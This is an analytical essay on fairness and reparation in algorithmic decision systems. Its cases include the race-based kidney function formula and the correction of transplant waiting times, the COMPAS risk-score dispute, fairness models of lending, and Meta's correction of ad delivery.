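In *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021), Davis, Williams and Yang propose building repair into algorithmic systems. They accuse fair machine learning researchers of "algorithmic idealism", which means designing systems as though people got ahead on merit and inequality came only from prejudiced individuals and faulty statistics. Designers who believe this try to make their systems neutral, but a neutral system will pass on any discrimination in schools, jobs and policing.

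Davis, Williams and Yang argue that no way of distributing resources is neutral, because it must make existing inequality worse, leave it in place or reduce it. Automated decisions are especially likely to entrench inequality, since they look objective, few people can inspect them, and institutions often have no technical means of undoing them. They assume designers have a moral duty to reduce inequality, and conclude that designers should give up on fairness, in the sense of treating everyone the same, and direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically denied them.

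Amazon tried to hide applicants' sex from its recruitment tool. A reparative version would use that information, giving more weight to applications from women, trans and non-binary people and perhaps less to those with signs of White masculinity. It would also correct for differences among women in age, race and disability. Davis, Williams and Yang make a similar proposal for COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A Black defendant would need a higher score than a White one to count as high-risk, and the data would be adjusted for the heavy policing of poor neighbourhoods.

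They also want different people to do the work. Archivists know how to decide which records to collect, so they could help choose the data. The people a system affects could help design it. Data for Black Lives, a network of engineers, mathematicians and activists, is reportedly training former prisoners in data science so that they can help reform criminal justice.

Davis, Williams and Yang would abandon a system, such as machine learning in hiring, if a reparative design can't achieve its aims. They approve of the campaigns that led companies and legislators to suspend police use of facial recognition. In *The Injustice of Fairness* (June 2026), Davis and Williams extend the case for repair over fairness to housing, education, dating and other fields.

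The charge of idealism is partly unfair. An auditor can check whether a court's scores are wrong equally often for Black and White defendants without believing that the two groups had equal chances in life. Technical corrections can also work, as Obermeyer's team showed by changing what their model predicted. The better version of the charge is that even a successful correction does not make up for earlier losses.

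The duty to reduce inequality is also more controversial than the premises before it, and anyone who accepts it still has to decide how large a boost to give and when to stop. The firm in the example hired 80 of 800 men and 10 of 200 equally qualified women. Women's fair share of the 90 jobs was 18, so the firm fell eight short. If it did this for ten years, it owes women 80 jobs. It can't make that up in one year, because it would have to hire 98 women (18 + 80) for only 90 jobs. It could hire 26 women a year for the next ten years, but few of them would be among the 80 it turned away, and most of the men who missed out would be people who had never gained from the old practice. *Algorithmic Reparation* leaves the size of the boost open, although it mentions a project to build tools that measure how far a decision system reduces inequality.

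### Reparation without a culprit

Young and the political theorist Catherine Lu have both objected to using the word "reparation" for structural injustice. In law, an identifiable wrongdoer makes reparation to an identifiable victim for a loss the wrongdoer caused. Sandy suffered a loss, but no landlord or agent broke the law, so it is unclear who should make reparation to her.

Davis, Williams and Yang agree that the legal idea fits badly and conclude that it is too narrow. Most of the harm that concerns them spreads through institutions, language and habits, so a remedy available only to people who can identify who wronged them would miss nearly all of it.

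This is a good reason to want some remedy for Sandy, but a weaker reason to call it reparation, which means more than a transfer of resources. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) draws on the philosopher Margaret Walker, for whom the main purpose of reparative justice is to answer the neglect or contempt that victims face. This requires those responsible to acknowledge the wrong and treat repair as something they owe. A company that adds points to women's applications while denying that it ever discriminated might make its workforce more equal, but on Walker's account it would not have repaired anything.

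The distinction also affects who gets help. A victim who has since become rich has no claim to help meant to reduce inequality, but she can still claim any reparation she is owed.

### What usually happens after harm

Organisations whose AI systems hurt people seldom compensate them. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,060 entries in a public register of AI incidents and sorted the responses by their aims.

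| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging the harm | 54% |
| Establishing who was responsible | 47% |
| Any remedy for those harmed | 15% |
| Any reform | 28% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Withdrawing the product or feature | 4% |

The most common response was a statement from the organisation responsible, which appeared in 51 per cent of cases. The percentages are rough, particularly the small ones. The register relies mostly on news reports, so it can miss private settlements and unpublicised changes. A language model did most of the coding, with 87 per cent accuracy on the type of response.

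Xiao and colleagues cite a New York City law as an example of how a response can stall. The law requires employers to disclose that they use AI in hiring and to publish audits, but an employer whose audit reveals a bias doesn't have to correct it. The kidney correction is unusual by comparison, because the body that ran the waiting list ordered hospitals to find the people who had lost waiting time and restore it.

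### A formula with a multiplier for race

Doctors can't easily measure how well someone's kidneys filter blood, so they estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. The resulting score, called eGFR, falls as the disease gets worse. The score is calculated with a fixed equation and no machine learning, but the equation still forms an algorithmic system together with the laboratories, hospitals and national waiting list that use the score.

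*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a 1999 equation that used a patient's race, age, sex and three blood measurements. The researchers who published it reasoned that because Black people have more muscle on average, and muscle produces creatinine, a given creatinine level would be less alarming in a Black patient. The two most widely used equations multiplied Black patients' scores by 1.210 and 1.159, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). Laboratories commonly printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else.

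The higher score mattered because people with advanced kidney disease in the United States can start to build up waiting time only when their score has fallen to about 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, or when they start dialysis. Waiting time largely determines who is offered a kidney from a deceased donor.

Suppose that in January 2019 a Black patient called Denise, who is not on dialysis, has a score of 20 before the multiplier. Her laboratory reports 20 × 1.159, or about 23.2, and she doesn't qualify. A White woman of the same age with the same blood test result qualifies that day. Denise's reported score reaches 20 only when her unadjusted score falls to 20 ÷ 1.159, or about 17.3. If she loses two points a year, that takes about 16 months, so she joins the list in May 2020. With the larger multiplier of 1.210, she would wait about 21 months.

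The same multiplier delayed some patients much more than others. Someone losing one point of kidney function a year would have waited about 2.7 years longer, and someone losing ten points only about three months longer.

Specialists disagreed for years about whether the adjustment was a mistake. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the adjustment came from studies that found higher creatinine levels in people who identified as Black. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) adds that some of these studies included few Black patients, and calls the theory behind them false. Obayemi and colleagues write that some doctors considered dropping race an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought it unscientific to sort patients into two races without considering their ancestry or social circumstances.

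Even if the difference in creatinine were real on average, Denise would not necessarily have more muscle than the White woman with the same result. The multiplier raised every Black patient's score by the same proportion, whatever their build, making all of them appear less ill. The dispute leaves some doubt about how much time each patient lost, because any patient whose higher score was accurate had not yet reached the cut-off when that score kept them off the list.

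### From a ban to a correction

A national task force recommended a formula without race in 2021. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the American waiting list, then banned hospitals from using race-based scores for transplant purposes, starting on 27 July 2022. The ban stopped the harm to new patients, but Denise was still 16 months behind.

The network first considered a scheme that encouraged hospitals to help restore lost time but didn't require them to, as described in OPTN's *Modify waiting time for candidates*. The board made the final policy compulsory and approved it unanimously in December 2022, according to *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit organisation that manages the transplant system.

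Between 5 January 2023 and 3 January 2024, hospitals had to tell every kidney candidate about the policy, search the whole waiting list for people who qualified, and apply to have those people's waiting time backdated (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). Hospitals must still check everyone who joins the list.

The waiting list must record the candidate as Black or African American, and an old record must show that they would have qualified earlier without the multiplier. If Denise's hospital finds her report from January 2019, her waiting time starts from that date. In March 2023, this would have increased her waiting time from two years and ten months to four years and two months. A typical wait is three to five years, so the change might bring her much closer to a transplant.

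The correction therefore makes up for identifiable losses. It doesn't steer kidneys to Black patients as a group, because a Black candidate whose records show no delay receives no correction. Race is the first condition because the multiplier applied only to patients whom laboratories classed as Black. (Whether the law should allow such a condition is a separate question.) A candidate's classification under the policy may not always match the laboratory's. In a public consultation on the policy, some people worried that hospitals might overlook candidates with mixed backgrounds.

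Because the losses have a definite size, nobody has to decide how large a boost to give. Denise lost about 16 months of waiting time, so she gets 16 months back. That estimate may be generous, because it assumes she would have joined the list on the day of the blood test. A patient of another race who is not on dialysis starts to build up time only when a hospital registers her, which may be months after she first qualifies.

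### Did it lead to more transplants?

Rohan Khazanchi, a doctor and health services researcher, and his colleagues published a national evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 181,314 people on the waiting list between January 2022 and June 2025. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had their waiting time corrected, gaining a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. The average gain was higher than the median, at about 2.4 years, because a few people gained far more than the rest, in one case more than 21 years.

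The policy applied to every hospital in the country, so the researchers could not compare hospitals with and without it. They instead used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the rates before a change, then tests whether the rates jump when the change takes effect and whether the trend differs afterwards. The figures below are transplants per 1,000 listings, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

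| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 56,344 | 124,970 |
| Jump when the policy began | +5.3 (3.5 to 7.0) | No significant change (−1.8 to 0.7) |
| Trend afterwards, per month | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) |

Black candidates' transplant rate rose when the policy began, then levelled off or fell slightly. The later decline was equally steep for other candidates, so it probably had little to do with the policy, and Black candidates seem to have kept most of their gain relative to other candidates.

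Another result makes it more likely that the corrections caused the jump. Waiting time affects who gets a kidney from a deceased donor, but a living donor usually gives a kidney to a particular person. HCPLive reports that deceased-donor transplants rose among Black candidates, before and after the start of dialysis, while living-donor transplants did not change significantly. If Black patients had been getting better care in general, we might expect both kinds of transplant to have risen.

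The design has weaknesses. The researchers had only a year of data from before January 2023, and the July 2022 ban fell in the middle of it, so their "before" period already included the first reform. Hospitals also had a year to apply for the corrections, so modeling the policy's effect as a sudden jump in January 2023 is rather crude.

A separate study by the transplant researcher Jesse Schold supports the main finding. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, reports that candidates who received a correction later got deceased-donor kidneys at a significantly higher rate. This comparison has its own problem because people who kept good medical records may also have been better placed to accept a transplant.

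By June 2025, 7,484 of the candidates with corrections had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is about 35 per cent of them, but many of these recipients would have had a transplant without the policy, so the jump of 5.3 per 1,000 listings is a better measure of its effect.

### Patients without the right records

Most Black candidates got no correction, though accounts of the national study differ on the share who did. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) gives 27 per cent and The Philadelphia Inquirer gives fewer than one in three, but 21,119 out of 56,344 would be about 37 per cent. Schold's study found that 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year.

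Some of the others had lost no time because, as WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney* reports, doctors had diagnosed their kidney failure without using the formula. But many people had probably lost time and could not prove it. Hospital staff spent evenings and weekends looking for years-old laboratory reports, sometimes from other health systems.

Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, kept a detailed count. Obayemi and colleagues followed the 274 Black patients whom UNOS had identified there as possible candidates for a correction:

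| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received a correction | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory record | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the waiting list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Almost as many patients lacked the right record as received a correction. Other hospitals have reported success rates of 26 and 54 per cent, compared with Northwestern's 40 per cent. The rates may differ partly because some hospitals asked patients' earlier doctors for old results, while others checked little beyond their own files.

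Obayemi and colleagues also cite reports that some clinics and health systems have erased their old race-based results. This can destroy a patient's evidence, because the correction depends on a record that the race-based score was above 20 when the unadjusted one was not. A clinic may see deleting a discredited score as part of ending the harm.

The policy can also leave behind people who had no kidney care until their kidneys failed, a situation doctors call "crashing onto dialysis". Suppose Marcus, who is also Black, had no regular doctor and started emergency dialysis in May 2020, the month Denise joined the list. They had the same waiting time until the policy put Denise 16 months ahead. The formula may never have delayed Marcus, because nobody had tested his kidneys. But if he had no doctor because he could not afford one, he may well have suffered the greater injustice.

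Khazanchi recognises this, and told Oza that some inequities might be "getting a little bit worse" because the policy favours people who had consistent care before they joined the list. Schold also suspects that patients with better access to care could get their old results more easily. The Northwestern figures give this only limited support. Patients with and without a correction did not differ significantly in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation, but the numbers were small and all the patients had already reached the list.

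A hospital could give a standard credit of, say, 1.7 years to everyone whose records are missing. This would help many people who had lost time, but it would also give time to some who had lost none. The more an institution relies on such presumptions, the closer it comes to steering resources to a group. Whether to do this depends partly on who should bear the risk of missing evidence. It seems harsh to put all of that risk on patients, who did not choose the formula and often had no control over their records.

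The network has moved towards stricter checks on hospitals instead. A proposal that went to its board in June 2025 would require each hospital to write down which sources it will search and to tell every candidate whether it found a qualifying record. Poff reports that 15 of the 24 comments on the network's website supported the proposal. All four that opposed it came from transplant hospitals. Several of the network's committees objected to notifying patients retrospectively because of the extra work.

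### People who never reach the list

Backdating can help only people on the waiting list, and most patients who might benefit from a transplant never get onto the list. HCPLive's *Why Fewer Than Half of Referred Patients Reach Kidney Transplant Evaluation* (2026) reports on a study of 720,348 Americans whose doctors referred them for a kidney transplant between 2014 and 2025. About half began the medical evaluation, 19 per cent reached the list and 10 per cent received a kidney.

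The evaluation can take months of scans, blood tests and cancer checks, which patients have to fit around dialysis several times a week. NYU Langone Health's *Reducing Barriers in the Evaluation Process May Improve Access to Lifesaving Procedures* says older patients, poorer patients and those whose first language was Spanish were especially unlikely to complete it. People who lived in rural areas or were unmarried were also less likely to finish. The researchers think this is partly because repeated trips are harder without transport or someone to help.

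None of these obstacles involves the race multiplier, so the correction does not remove them. On Wolff's conditions, they look like part of a mechanism that will keep producing unequal access after every hospital has finished its search. To change it, hospitals would have to alter how patients move from referral to the list, for example by combining appointments, paying for transport or giving each patient a guide through the process. This would also help White patients in rural areas, whom the multiplier had not wronged.

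The multiplier may also have harmed people whom the correction cannot help. Some patients probably saw a specialist too late to prepare for a transplant, and never joined the list. Others died before 2023. Obayemi and colleagues give a five-year survival rate of about 41 per cent for people on haemodialysis, the usual form of dialysis, so a delay of two or three years could easily be fatal.

### Who bears the cost?

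There are not enough kidneys for everyone on the list. When Denise moves up 16 months, she passes other people who are also ill, and one of them may wait longer as a result.

The national study found no significant drop in transplants for other patients. In a commentary, several doctors described the findings as "debunking faulty zero-sum concerns". Khazanchi was more careful, telling Oza that the result might reflect an increase in available kidneys after the policy began.

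A rough calculation supports his caution. The study had about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black listings would have meant about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for everyone else (5.3 ÷ 2.2). The study's confidence interval for everyone else extends only to a fall of 1.8 per 1,000, so other patients probably did not lose one kidney for each one that Black patients gained. But without the policy, other patients would presumably have received some of the extra kidneys, so their rate may be lower than it would otherwise have been even if it did not fall.

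Black candidates who received no correction may also have lost out, but the comparison by race hides this. Denise moves ahead of Marcus and others in this group too. Because the study counts all Black candidates together, any losses in this group would only make the average gain for Black candidates look smaller.

The new formula gives Black patients slightly lower scores than before and everyone else slightly higher ones, with the small drawback that some non-Black patients now reach the cut-off a little later.

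It may still be fair to ask other patients to wait longer. The list is supposed to favour people who have been eligible for longest. Someone who was ahead of Denise only because of the multiplier had an advantage that this principle did not support, so they lose nothing they had a right to keep. This reasoning justifies giving Denise back the 16 months she lost, but moving up a Black patient who had lost no time would need a different argument, such as one based on the wider injustices that make Black Americans more than three times as likely as White Americans to have kidney failure.

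The burden has nevertheless fallen on the wrong people in one sense. Hospitals and the transplant network have spent staff time, while other patients have given up places in the queue. When what people lost is not scarce in this way, institutions can make up the loss. Khazanchi has called for a similar remedy for race-based lung tests, which affect how much compensation workers receive. An insurer or employer could correct those payments without taking anything from another patient.

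### The class action

Money is also the only remedy left for patients who got a kidney late. Anthony Randall, a Black patient at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, sued UNOS and the hospital in April 2023 and then received a transplant. Midpage's *Anthony Randall v. United Network* (2024) summarises a March 2024 ruling that the transplant had ended his claim for an order changing the defendants' conduct. Credit for more waiting time would not help him now. But the judge let his discrimination claims continue and rejected the argument that he had sued too late.

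*Kidney Transplant*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Keller Rohrback, reports that the court partly approved a class action on 25 March 2026 and that the defendants' attempt to appeal failed. The firm filed another class action in Washington State that July. The plaintiffs seek to represent Black patients who received a correction or would have qualified for one. If the suits succeed, some people whom backdating did not help could receive compensation, and the burden would fall on the defendants rather than on other patients. No court has yet decided whether UNOS or the hospitals are liable.

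UNOS denies that it is responsible. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that in September 2026 UNOS was trying to get out of a proposed class action, arguing that its policy had been "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores. UNOS had described the patients as disadvantaged by the old formula when it announced the correction. It can consistently hold that the formula harmed them and that someone else was responsible, but on Walker's account of reparation, whoever was responsible still owes the patients an acknowledgement.

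## Changing the decision rule or changing what follows from it

When American hospitals dropped the race multiplier, they changed a decision rule and left the long transplant evaluation as it was. People who want to make an algorithmic system fairer can change the decision rule, for example by moving a cut-off, or they can make a structural intervention, which changes what leads up to the decision or what happens to people after it. Much of the argument for looking beyond the rule grew out of a dispute about a score used in courts, in which both sides' calculations were correct.

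### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, recounts the evidence from pretrial cases in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk 1.9 times as often as White defendants.

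Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test, and several academics agreed. They thought fairness required a "high-risk" label to mean a similar chance of reoffending for Black and White defendants, and COMPAS's label did. In the terms used earlier, ProPublica showed that COMPAS lacked error-rate parity, and Northpointe showed that it was calibrated. Computer scientists soon proved that a score can almost never have both calibration and error-rate parity when the groups' base rates differ.

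Suppose, for example, that a tool scores 1,000 defendants in Group A, half of whom will reoffend, and 1,000 in Group B, a fifth of whom will. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people it rates "high" and 10 per cent of those it rates "low" go on to reoffend, so the tool is calibrated. If h is the share of a group that it rates "high", then 0.6h + 0.1(1 − h) must equal the group's base rate, so h is 0.8 in Group A and 0.2 in Group B.

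| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 800 (480 reoffend, 320 do not) | 200 (120 reoffend, 80 do not) |
| Rated low | 200 (20 reoffend, 180 do not) | 800 (80 reoffend, 720 do not) |
| False positive rate | 320 of 500, or 64% | 80 of 800, or 10% |
| False negative rate | 20 of 500, or 4% | 80 of 200, or 40% |

Someone who would not have reoffended is more than six times as likely to get a high rating in Group A as in Group B, although a high rating means the same thing in both.

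The general relationship follows from counting people in this way. Let b be the base rate, v the share of high-rated people who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If two groups have different base rates, a tool can't have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups unless it never makes a mistake.

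A court could make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up calibration. To bring Group A's rate down to 10 per cent, it could randomly choose 675 of the 800 people rated high-risk and treat them as low-risk. It would then be treating 875 members of Group A as low-risk, and 425 of them, or 49 per cent, would reoffend. In Group B, 10 per cent of the people rated low-risk would still reoffend.

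### Green's way out

Green accepts the mathematics but regards the conflict as a symptom of two other problems. One is that the groups' base rates differ. Green attributes this to past and present discrimination, which has left more Black Americans living in conditions that lead to crime, and adds that biased arrests don't fully explain the difference. The other is the harm that can follow from a high score. A defendant may be jailed before trial, which makes conviction more likely and later employment less likely.

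Green has a powerful argument that more accurate scores are not enough. If the tool in the example never made a mistake, it would rate exactly 500 people high in Group A and 200 in Group B. It would be calibrated and have error-rate parity, which would resolve the COMPAS dispute. But if the court jailed everyone with a high rating, it would still jail half of Group A and a fifth of Group B. On Green's account, this would compound the injustices that had raised Group A's risk.

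Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", starts with two questions: whether the disparity reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If so, reformers should first look for changes to make before and after the decision, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. Before the decision, wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing can reduce crime and so bring the base rates closer together. After it, courts can make a high score less damaging. Green reports that several jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without any rise in reoffending. Some programmes respond to high risk with practical support. Algorithms could help here too, and several states already use them to clear old criminal records faster.

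The same reasoning applies to college admissions. Americans argue about whether to judge every applicant by one standard or give disadvantaged applicants extra credit. Green also proposes reducing the inequality between schools and creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree, so that less depends on admissions decisions.

These changes do not fully escape the problem, because the measures still conflict until the base rates are equal, and changing the consequences can shift the burden of the errors to the other group. Suppose a high rating leads to help from a support worker instead of jail. The harmful mistake is now to miss someone who needed support, and the tool misses 4 per cent of those people in Group A and 40 per cent in Group B. Group B would have a fair complaint, much like that of the Latino residents whom the Los Angeles homelessness model misses most often. But it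 would be far less serious than a complaint about wrongful detention, and lowering the stakes is a large part of what Green wants.

Timing is a harder problem, because a judge with twenty defendants to see this morning can't wait for better schools. Green replies that reformers can take small steps in whatever order politics allows, and keeps the ordinary fairness measures for decisions that involve no social hierarchy. That leaves open which cut-off a court should use in the meantime in the cases where hierarchy matters most. Green also concedes that people will disagree about what counts as a hierarchy, and that those who benefit from one will resist changing it.

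### When a fairness rule hurts the people it is meant to help

Green complains that fairness measures change too little. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that these measures can also do damage. Their model of lending decisions includes a step that is usually left out, the loan's effect on the borrower's credit score.

Take the bank that earns $400 on a good loan and loses $2,000 on a bad one, so that it breaks even at a repayment chance of about 0.83. Suppose that repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above 0.75. The bank has 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group:

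| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Bank's average result per loan | Average change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | +$160 | +30 |
| 20 | 0.8 | −$80 | +10 |
| 60 | 0.6 | −$560 | −30 |

If the bank cares only about profit, it lends to the top 20, and the average score of all 100 applicants rises by 6 points. Lending to the next 20 as well would bring the rise to 8 points. Now suppose the bank lends to 70 per cent of a better-off group, and a new rule requires equal selection rates. The bank must then lend to 70 of the 100 applicants, including another 30 whose chance of repaying is 0.6. The average score of the 100 ends up 1 point lower than if the bank had refused them all.

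Liu and colleagues plot a group's average gain against the number of loans it receives as an "outcome curve", which rises at first and then falls. They assume that the bank is more selective than the borrower's interest requires, because a default usually costs a bank many times what it earns on a good loan. On that assumption, a profit-seeking bank never lowers the group's average score, but it often makes too few loans. A fairness rule can therefore help by increasing lending, though it may push the bank too far along the curve.

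This is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small. A bank can also equalise its selection rates by refusing more people in the better-off group, but if that group contains most of its good customers, the bank loses less money by making some bad loans to the smaller group.

A different fairness rule doesn't reliably avoid the problem. The bank could approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group, which is one of the two conditions for error-rate parity. In some populations this rule avoids harm that equal selection rates would cause, but in others it makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit. Liu and colleagues found that neither rule is better in every case.

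These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. The model also covers only a single round of lending, treats a refusal as harmless, and measures a group's welfare by its average score. The average hides the fact that, of the 30 extra borrowers in the example, 18 would repay and benefit, and 12 would default. Some people would say that the applicants should be allowed to take that risk.

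Liu and colleagues add that a fairness rule will help in more cases if the bank underestimates how well a disadvantaged group repays, because the bank then lends the group too little to begin with. The case for the rule is therefore stronger when the data are more biased against the group.

They propose aiming at the outcome directly. A regulator or the bank itself would decide how much profit to give up and, within that limit, choose the number of loans that most improves the group's position. In the example, the bank would make 40 loans and give up $1,600. To do this, it has to know how its loans affect borrowers, which few fairness tests require.

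The bank may get some of that money back. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines what happens when the same applicants return. Suppose a borrower at the break-even point, with a 0.83 chance of repaying, does repay, and her chance of repaying the next loan rises to 0.88. That loan will earn the bank $112 on average. If she defaults, the bank can refuse her next time. The first loan therefore makes no profit on average but is worth about $93 later (0.83 × $112). If the bank refuses her the first loan, her chance of repaying stays at 0.83.

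Valdrighi and colleagues prove that in conditions like these, if a lender gives fairness little or no weight, some fairer policy would do at least as well for both the lender and the disadvantaged group, and better for one of them. This holds for policies that never lower any group's approval rate. If the lender may also refuse more people in the better-off group, the result holds only if its gains from the disadvantaged group outweigh its losses from the better-off group. The result fits the earlier example, in which a few more loans helped the disadvantaged group but many more hurt it.

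A bank that judges its lending system by accuracy, counting every good payer it turned away as an error, can score better when a borrower's prospects get worse. An applicant near the break-even point is hard to classify. After she defaults, she is less likely to repay another loan, so the bank can refuse her with less risk of being wrong. An auditor therefore has to check separately whether borrowers are better or worse off.

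### Changing the penalty instead of the cut-off

Under all of these policies, a missed payment does a fixed amount of damage. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, ask what happens if a government or lender changes that amount.

In their model, each person has some chance p of paying on time, and the bank approves everyone whose p is above a cut-off. An approved borrower's p rises by k if she pays on time and falls by c × k if she pays late, where c measures how harsh the penalty is. On average, her p therefore changes by k(p − c(1 − p)). If the bank refuses someone, that person's p stays the same.

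Suppose k is 0.1 and c is 2. For a borrower from a better-off group whose chance is 0.8, a loan changes that chance by 0.1 × (0.8 − 2 × 0.2) = +0.04. For a borrower from a disadvantaged group whose chance is 0.6, the change is 0.1 × (0.6 − 2 × 0.4) = −0.02.

| Policy | Stronger borrower | Weaker borrower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Lend to both | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
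| Refuse the weaker borrower | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Lend to both and halve c for both | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Lend to both and cut c to zero for the weaker borrower | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The bank widens the gap whether it approves or refuses the weaker borrower. Only the last policy narrows the gap, by removing her penalty for late payment.

Zhang and Hosoi prove a general version of this. They assume that the bank must use one cut-off for everybody, as American lending law requires, and that for any level of p, the share of people above it is at least as large in the better-off group as in the worse-off group. For some of the results, they also assume that nobody's p reaches zero or one during the round. When c is 2, a loan helps on average only if p is above two thirds, so a cut-off of two thirds is best for both groups. The better-off group gains at least as much from this cut-off,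 because more of its members are above it and they tend to be further above it.

In one corollary, they go further and claim that no cut-off can narrow the gap, which is too strong. Suppose the two borrowers start at 0.6 and 0.4, and the bank approves only the first. If she falls to 0.58 and the second stays at 0.4, the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.18, but only because a bad loan has hurt the better-off borrower, while the other has gained nothing. In the abstract, they allow for this case by stating that disparities persist unless the bank departs from the policy that is best for both groups.

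Under another proposition, if the bank keeps applying the same cut-off and nothing else changes, everyone eventually either becomes certain to repay or gets stuck below the cut-off. Refusal changes nothing in the model, so nobody who falls below the cut-off ever gets back above it. Zhang and Hosoi recognise that in real life people find better jobs or inherit money, but their claim is about what lending does by itself.

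They then compare three policy options: changing only the cut-off, softening the penalty for everyone, or softening it twice as much for the disadvantaged group alone. The last two rows of the table illustrate the second and third options. Targeting the weaker borrower leaves a smaller gap and also produces a larger total gain, 0.10 compared with 0.08, because a lighter penalty is worth most to people who are likely to pay late.

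This helps to explain a surprising result in their simulations, which followed 1,000 people for 20 rounds. Policymakers who cared mainly about the total gain often did best by targeting the disadvantaged group. For those who cared mainly about equality, the best option was often to change only the cut-off, because the easiest way to close a gap is to make the better-off group worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. Zhang and Hosoi take this as a reason not to make equality the only goal, and they discuss prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worst off should count for more. The best policy also depended heavily on where the groups started. For instance, if both were already doing well and close together, softening the penalty for everyone was often better.

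### The mortgage simulation and its limits

Zhang and Hosoi also tried the model on mortgage applications in Massachusetts. The public record of applications includes each applicant's race but not whether they later paid late. Records from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, include late payments but not race. The researchers therefore trained a model on 8,867 Fannie Mae loans from 2017, using only four details that appeared in both sets of records, such as loan size and the borrower's debts relative to income. They then used it to estimate the risk of late payment for people who applied in 2021.

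White applicants had better estimated chances of paying on time than Black applicants at every level, as the propositions require. The researchers then simulated repeated rounds of lending. When c was below 1, both groups approached certain repayment without any help. When c was 2, the best cut-off brought the White average to about 0.94 and the Black average to about 0.90. If a policymaker could make a large cut to a harsh penalty, the best choice was to cut it for everyone. If only smaller cuts were possible, the best choice depended more on how much the policymaker valued equality.

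These numbers illustrate the model and are not a forecast for Massachusetts. The four details explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in late payment in a simple linear test, and adding the borrower's credit score raised that to about 7 per cent. The simulation also makes every household apply again in each round, which homeowners don't do. It leaves out people who never applied because they couldn't afford to, so it probably understates the racial gap.

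The model's larger omission is the cost of leniency. It leaves out the lender's profits and assumes that borrowers behave the same whatever the penalty. If lenders recover their losses by charging higher interest, or if some borrowers pay late because doing so has become cheap, the benefit will be smaller than the table shows. The benefit could also be larger, because harsh terms can cause defaults.

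Still, c corresponds to things that governments and lenders can change. Credit agencies could lower people's scores less after one late payment. Lenders can offer forbearance, which lets a borrower pause payments during a crisis, and many low-income and minority borrowers used it early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Zhang and Hosoi suggest that the model may suit renting even better than mortgages, since a landlord may file for eviction after a single missed payment. Building affordable homes would instead raise everyone's chance of paying on time. None of these measures would alter the debt market itself, and Zhang and Hosoi admit that changes on that scale are hard to model.

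### Meta's correction for housing adverts

The lending results come from models, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has tried a correction at the decision point on real people. In 2022 it settled a case in which the US Department of Justice accused it of discriminating in how it delivered housing adverts. An advertiser may ask to reach everyone in a city, but Meta's software still selects who sees the advert, partly by predicting who will click. Earlier audits had found that this could skew an audience by race or sex even when the advertiser had not asked for it.

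*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains Meta's remedy, the Variance Reduction System. Whenever a user opens a page, adverts compete in an automatic auction. Each advert's value is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. Meta normally sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf. The new system checks how an advert's views have divided between groups so far, then raises or lowers the bid for particular users to correct any imbalance.

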